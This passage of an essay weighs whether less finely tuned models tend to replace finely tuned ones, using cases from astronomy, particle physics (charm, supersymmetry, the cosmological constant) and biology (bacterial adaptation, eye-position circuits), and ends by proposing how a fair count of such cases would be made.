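Ptolemy's Earth-centred model was finely tuned, because it had to assume that Mercury and Venus circle the Earth at the same average rate as the Sun. Copernicus's model of 1543 removed that assumption. So did the model that Tycho Brahe published in 1588, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. The Sun, Earth and planets move relative to one another in the same way in both models, so both explain why Mercury and Venus stay near the Sun. The tuning could therefore count against Ptolemy's model, but it gave astronomers no reason to prefer Copernicus's model to Tycho's. That reason came mainly from Newton's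 theory of gravity, which accounts for the planets' elliptical orbits and implies that the massive Sun cannot circle the Earth.

Darwin argued that common ancestry explains better than special creation why species in regions with different climates can resemble one another. Azhar and Loeb say we would naturally describe special creation as finely tuned. But special creation has no equations or parameter with a range, so neither G nor D is defined for it. Its more obvious fault is that it could accommodate any pattern of resemblances.

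The third example concerns hadrons, the particles that feel the strong force. By the 1960s physicists had found a large number of them. Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and the gluons that bind them, replaced a long list of unexplained hadron masses with one coupling and a few quark masses. Azhar and Loeb cite the theory in a footnote as a success of parsimony. It prevailed even though it is more finely tuned on the local measure. The proton's mass has a sensitivity of about 90 to the coupling in quantum chromodynamics, compared with 1 in a model that simply takes that mass as a parameter.

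### The charm quark

Particle physics has a better example, in which theorists used an argument about tuning before anyone knew the answer. Neutral kaons are short-lived particles that come in two forms whose masses differ by only seven parts in 10¹⁵. Around 1970 physicists knew of three kinds of quark. With only those three, the calculated mass difference grows as Λ², where Λ is the energy up to which the theory holds.

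The calculated difference stays below the measured one only if Λ is small. Craig's review *Naturalness* (2022) puts the limit at about 3 GeV, while *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) puts it at 2 GeV. If the three-quark theory had held up to 300 GeV, this contribution would have been about ten thousand times the measured difference, and an unrelated contribution would have had to cancel it to one part in ten thousand.

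Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani had proposed a fourth quark, charm, in 1970. For each contribution from the up quark, the charm quark adds one with the opposite sign. The contributions would cancel completely if the two quarks had equal masses, but because their masses differ, a remainder proportional to m_c² − m_u² is left. *The GIM Mechanism* (2013) explains that this difference replaces Λ². A limit on the energy at which something new must appear thus becomes an estimate of the charm quark's mass. According to *The Arrival of Charm*, the 1970 argument already implied an upper limit of about 2 GeV on that mass.

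In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee calculated the charm quark's mass from the kaon mass difference and got about 1.5 GeV. The low value worried them, because experimenters did not seem to have seen such a light quark. Gaillard (2002), in *Probing New Physics*, recalls that they "rounded it off" to 2 GeV, until a reader of the draft insisted that they had found 1.5. They then reported 1.5 GeV, but added a second calculation that gave the safer value of 2 GeV. Experimenters discovered charm later that year, with a mass of about 1.2 GeV.

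The prediction was a success, but its precision was partly luck. *Kaon and Charm Physics* warns against taking the accuracy of the simple estimate too seriously. A different kaon decay gave Gaillard and Lee only an upper limit of 9 GeV on the charm quark's mass, and a rival calculation, *K(l) ---> 2mu, k(l) ---> 2gamma, and quark masses in gauge models* (1974), put it at about 5 GeV. Arkady Vainshtein and Iosif Khriplovich had drawn similar inferences slightly before Gaillard and Lee.

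It is also unclear how much credit a principle about tuning deserves. Physicists had other reasons to expect a fourth quark, which explained why certain decays are so rare and removed an inconsistency from the theory of the weak force. Once they assumed it existed, calculating its mass from a measured quantity was ordinary inference. Tuning came in through the assumption, which turned out to be right, that no other large contribution cancelled the charm quark's. The top quark, which Gaillard and Lee did not consider, contributes almost nothing to the difference because it couples so weakly to the lighter quarks.

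Craig lists further successes but calls them postdictions, because the relevant particles were already known. One concerns the charged pion, which electromagnetic effects make slightly heavier than the neutral pion. The size of the difference suggests that something new should appear at about 850 MeV, and the rho meson has a mass of 775 MeV. Another concerns the electron, whose own electric field would make it far too heavy if contributions from the positron did not cancel most of the effect.

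### Supersymmetry at the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists applied the same reasoning to the Higgs particle. If nothing new appears below the Planck scale, the quantum corrections to the square of its mass must cancel to more than thirty digits. Supersymmetry would remove most of this tuning if the partner particles are not too heavy. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to find them.

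*Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025), a review by one of the two large LHC collaborations, covers searches in nearly every accessible type of collision and reports no discovery. The top squark, the supersymmetric partner of the top quark, matters most for the Higgs mass because the top quark interacts with the Higgs field more strongly than any other known particle. *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* (Greco, 2026) reports that ATLAS, the other collaboration, excludes top squarks with masses up to 1230 GeV if the lightest supersymmetric particle is massless. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) gives a mass limit of 2440 GeV for gluinos, the partners of gluons, if they decay into top quarks.

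Newer data have moved these limits only slightly. *Search for direct pair production of top squarks in pp collisions* (2026) added collisions from 2022 and 2023 and raised the limit for one type of event by about 10 per cent, to 1060 GeV. In November 2026 the CMS collaboration reported another search, *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production* (2026), which also found no excess. It excludes some partners of the weak force carriers and Higgs particles up to 1120 GeV, but top squarks only up to 500–540 GeV when they are not much heavier than the particle they decay into. The LHC's third run ended in May 2026 with more than twice the data of the second, so more searches will follow.

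How much tuning these limits imply depends on the measure. One common measure compares the square of the Higgs mass, about 125 GeV, with the correction from top squarks,

δm² ≈ (3y²/8π²) M² ln(Λ²/M²),

where M is the top squarks' mass, y is the strength of the top quark's coupling to the Higgs field (about 1), and Λ is the energy at which the partners acquire their masses. Dividing δm² by 125² gives these approximate values:

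| Top squark mass | Λ | Tuning |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 540 GeV | 10¹⁶ GeV | 43 |
| 1230 GeV | 10⁵ GeV | 32 |
| 1230 GeV | 10¹⁶ GeV | 220 |
| 10,000 GeV | 10¹⁶ GeV | 13,000 |

A tuning of 220 means that other terms must cancel the correction to about one part in 220. The last row matters because, in the simplest supersymmetric model, a Higgs mass of 125 GeV requires either top squarks above about 10,000 GeV or nearly maximal mixing between the two kinds of top squark. So the discovery of the Higgs particle may have done as much as the failure to find supersymmetric particles to make supersymmetry look tuned.

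*Constrained Supersymmetry after two years of LHC data* (2012) found a tuning of at least 193.5 in a version of supersymmetry with few parameters. *The current status of fine-tuning in supersymmetry* (van Beekveld, Caron and Ruiz de Austri, 2019) searched four versions for the least tuned settings that experiments still allowed. The minimum tuning ranged from 63 to 571 across these versions by the Barbieri–Giudice measure, but only from 3 to 38 by a newer "electroweak" measure.

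The electroweak measure takes the equation for the Z boson's mass at low energy and divides its largest term by M_Z²/2. It leaves out how the terms arose from parameters at higher energies. Baer, Barger and Sengupta (2026), in *Can blind spots save neutralino dark matter in natural supersymmetry models?*, argue that this is the right approach and that the older measures exaggerate tuning by factors of 10 to 1000, because they treat quantities that a complete theory would link as if they were independent. If the electroweak measure must be 30 or less, top squarks can weigh up to about 3000 GeV and gluinos 6000 to 9000 GeV, far beyond present limits. Only the higgsinos, the partners of the Higgs particles, have to be light, at about 100 to 350 GeV.

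The objection about links between parameters is reasonable. In an example from Van Beekveld and colleagues, setting the partners' masses equal at high energy reduces the largest coefficient for those masses by a factor of about seven. Two models that predict exactly the same particles can therefore have very different sensitivities. But nobody knows which links are real, so this argument shows only that the value could be low. For this reason, Van Beekveld and colleagues treat a low electroweak value as necessary but not sufficient for a natural model.

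The choice of parameter ranges causes problems here too. *pMSSM versus complete models and the excellent prospects for top-squark discovery* (2026) notes that a survey with very high upper limits on the parameters could suggest both that the LHC has excluded only a tiny part of the possibilities and that supersymmetry is almost never natural.

Dark matter searches also test the surviving natural models. Light higgsinos, if stable, would make up part of dark matter, and the LZ experiment, which looks for dark matter particles striking atomic nuclei, should probably have detected them. Baer and colleagues looked for model settings at which the expected signal nearly vanishes and found that almost none were natural. They conclude that the higgsinos are probably unstable. That may be true, but it keeps the tuning of one number low by adding a separate assumption.

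Supersymmetry, the less finely tuned rival, has so far not replaced the standard model, but that does not refute supersymmetry. Even a tuning of 220 would be far milder than the standard model's tuning to thirty digits, and van Beekveld and colleagues caution against judging the theory on tuning alone. Tuning nevertheless failed as a forecast in this case. Physicists used the argument to work out roughly where to look, as they had with charm, but this time they found nothing there.

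### The cosmological constant

The same kind of argument fails much worse for the cosmological constant. The density of dark energy is about 10⁻¹²³ in Planck units, but quantum fluctuations contribute roughly Λ⁴, where Λ is the energy up to which ordinary quantum theory holds. If Λ is at the Planck scale, this contribution is about 1, so something has to cancel it to about 123 digits.

With charm, the remedy was a new particle at a low enough energy. Here Λ would have to be about 0.002 electronvolts, or a length of about a tenth of a millimetre. Physicists understand nature well at that scale and have found no such particle. Craig also notes that natural solutions are hard to reconcile with known physics at energies around one electronvolt. Even if supersymmetry had appeared at 1000 GeV and removed every contribution from higher energies, the rest would still have to cancel to about 58 digits.

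Physicists have used this model of the universe, with its unexplained constant, since observations in 1998 showed that the expansion is accelerating. No model with less fine-tuning has replaced it in all that time, but whether one will is best treated as an open question.

### How bacteria adapt

In one case from biology, experimenters could change the parameters. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs interrupted by tumbles, which point it in a new direction. When the concentration of an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate rises, the bacterium tumbles less often and so keeps swimming in the same direction longer. Within minutes it returns to its original tumbling rate, even though the attractant remains. This exact adaptation lets it respond to further changes over a wide range of concentrations.

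Receptors on the cell's surface control the tumbling. Attractant makes them less active, and small chemical tags called methyl groups make them more active. One enzyme adds the tags and another removes them. Several earlier models could produce exact adaptation only if the tags precisely offset the effect of the attractant, which required special values for the reaction rates.

In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a model that needs no such match. In a simplified version, the first enzyme adds tags at a constant rate R. The second removes them only from active receptors, at a rate BA/(K + A), where A is the number of active receptors and B and K describe the enzyme. The system settles when the two rates are equal, which gives

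A = KR/(B − R),

provided that B is larger than R. The attractant's concentration does not appear in this formula. Attractant lowers A for a while, so the removal of tags slows down, tags accumulate, and A climbs back to exactly the same value.

A small change to Barkai and Leibler's model would make exact adaptation depend on tuning. Suppose the second enzyme removed tags from all tagged receptors, whether active or not. The same equation would then fix the number of tagged receptors, M, instead of A. If attractant halved the share of them that are active, activity would stay at half its old level unless something else, such as K, doubled. If K can change by any factor from 0 to 10, and adaptation counts as exact when activity returns to within 10 per cent of its old value, the factor has to lie between 1.8 and 2.2, so G is 1.4 and D is 0.42. Barkai and Leibler's version needs no such factor,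 and its D for adaptation is 1.

Uri Alon, Michael Surette, Barkai and Leibler tested the model in 1999. They engineered bacteria so they could control the amount of the tag-adding enzyme, and varied it from about half to about fifty times the normal level. The tumbling rate and the time needed to adapt changed a great deal, but the precision of adaptation stayed the same within the accuracy of the experiment.

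This is the strongest case for Azhar and Loeb's claim. Barkai and Leibler set out to avoid fine-tuning, their model made a prediction that tuned models did not, and the experiment confirmed it. The test also shows that the choice of observable matters. In the formula, A depends on R, so the model is sensitive for the steady tumbling rate but not for exact adaptation, and the bacteria showed the same pattern.

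But biologists have a special reason to expect insensitive mechanisms. Even genetically identical cells contain different amounts of each protein. A mechanism that worked only for exact amounts would fail in most cells, and natural selection would tend to remove it. A finely tuned model of a cell is therefore probably false, whatever its explanatory depth. No similar process is known to select the constants of physics.

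The model also depends on a special assumption, that the second enzyme removes tags only from active receptors. If it removed them from inactive receptors too, adaptation would no longer be exact. Barkai and Leibler replaced a precise number with a rule about what an enzyme does. Biochemists can at least study such a rule in isolation, while cosmologists cannot isolate the laws of the early universe.

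### Holding the eyes still

After the eyes move to a new position, a group of nerve cells in the brainstem keeps them there by continuing to fire at a steady rate. A single cell forgets its input in about a tenth of a second, yet the eyes can stay in place for ten seconds or more, even in the dark. The standard explanation is that the cells excite one another. If t is the time in which the activity of a single cell fades, and feedback replaces a fraction w of the activity that would otherwise be lost, the activity of the whole circuit fades over a time

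T = t/(1 − w).

With t = 0.1 seconds, holding the eyes for 10 seconds requires w = 0.99. If w falls to 0.98, T is only 5 seconds. If w rises to 1.01, the activity grows instead of fading, and the eyes drift away from the centre faster and faster. The sensitivity of T to w is w/(1 − w), or 99. Keeping T between 5 and 20 seconds requires w to be between 0.98 and 0.995. If w could be anything from 0 to 1, G is therefore 1.8 and D is 0.35.

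Theorists have proposed circuits that need less tuning. In 2002 Alexei Koulakov and colleagues described one made of units that are stable in two states, on and off. The number of units that are on represents the eye's position, and a small error in the feedback is not enough to flip any of them. In 2003 Mark Goldman and colleagues proposed that these two-state units could be in the dendrites, the branches through which a nerve cell receives its inputs. The drawback is that such a circuit stores positions in small steps and ignores very weak signals.

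Experiments have not clearly favoured these models. In 2001 Emre Aksay and colleagues injected brief pulses of current into single cells of this circuit in goldfish. The cells' firing changed during the pulse but not lastingly, which suggests that the network holds the memory, rather than individual cells acting as switches. The result does not exclude switches in distant dendrites, or switches made of many cells.

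In 2004 Guy Major and colleagues reported an experiment in which they moved the scene around goldfish in time with their eyes, so that a steady gaze appeared to the fish to drift. Over tens of minutes to hours the circuit changed, and the fish's eyes actually began to drift, towards the centre or away from it depending on the training. Normal vision gradually restored the steady gaze. The brain therefore seems able to use visual errors to keep w close to the required value.

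If that is right, the finely tuned circuit may be broadly correct, but it lacked an account of how the tuning comes about. Whether adding learning makes the model less finely tuned depends on which parameter is assessed. The eye's behaviour is very sensitive to the present value of w but much less sensitive to its value before learning. Similarly, flatness is very sensitive to the density after inflation but not to the density before it.

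### What a fair count would need

The record is mixed. Exact adaptation strongly supports the claim, and charm supports it with qualifications. The astronomical example is weak, the biological example about creation cannot be counted for or against the claim, and the strong force can be read either way. Supersymmetry has so far been a disappointment, the eye circuit may remain finely tuned, and the cosmological constant is still unexplained. But we cannot learn much from counting these cases, because they are not a random sample.

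People looking for examples of progress tend to remember models that lost to better ones and overlook finely tuned models still in use, such as the explanation of how stars make carbon. In the early 1950s Fred Hoyle argued that stars could make enough carbon from helium only if the carbon nucleus had an excited state at very nearly the right energy, and experimenters found it in 1953. The state lies 0.38 MeV above the energy of three separate helium nuclei. At 100 million degrees, the sensitivity of the reaction rate to this gap is about 44, well above Barbieri and Giudice's threshold. Astronomers still accept the explanation after more than seventy years. Nuclear theorists have since worked to derive the energy from the underlying forces, but that would explain the parameter without making the rate less sensitive to it.

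Failed attempts to explain a striking number also tend to disappear from such lists. In the 1930s Paul Dirac noticed that several enormous ratios in physics are similar in size, including the age of the universe in units set by the proton and the weakness of gravity between protons. He inferred that gravity weakens as the universe ages, which observations do not support. In 1961 Robert Dicke pointed out that anyone who asks about the age of the universe must live after some stars have made heavy elements and before all stars have burned out. That range of ages accounts for Dirac's match without a new law. Craig concludes instead that Dirac was right to ask why the proton is so light, even though his answer was wrong, because physicists later found an answer in the strong force.

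Selection can also distort the record in the other direction. Craig notes that the famous naturalness problems are, by definition, the unsolved ones. Physicists who look only at the Higgs mass and the cosmological constant may forget the parameters that have already turned out to be natural.

A fair count would start with a list of models that scientists considered finely tuned at some past date, chosen without regard to what happened to them later. It would have to specify the measure, the observable and the range of each parameter beforehand, since whether the strong force counts as finely tuned depends on the measure. It would then record which models were replaced by less finely tuned ones, which by equally or more finely tuned ones, and which survived.

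The count would also need a comparison group. Suppose that less finely tuned models had replaced 60 out of 100 finely tuned ones within fifty years. This would be little evidence about tuning if 60 out of 100 ordinary models had also been replaced by better ones. Even a fall in tuning could be misleading, because almost any successor to one of the most finely tuned models of its time will be less finely tuned, just as the children of very tall parents tend to be shorter than their parents.

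Finally, someone would have to judge why each change happened. If a new model was adopted because it fitted new data, its lower tuning may have been a by-product. The most important cases are those in which scientists first identified the tuning, then used it to make a prediction and tested it. Charm, supersymmetry and bacterial adaptation all meet that standard to some degree. The predictions succeeded for charm and bacterial adaptation, but the results for supersymmetry have been disappointing so far. Three cases are far too few to show how reliable the method is.
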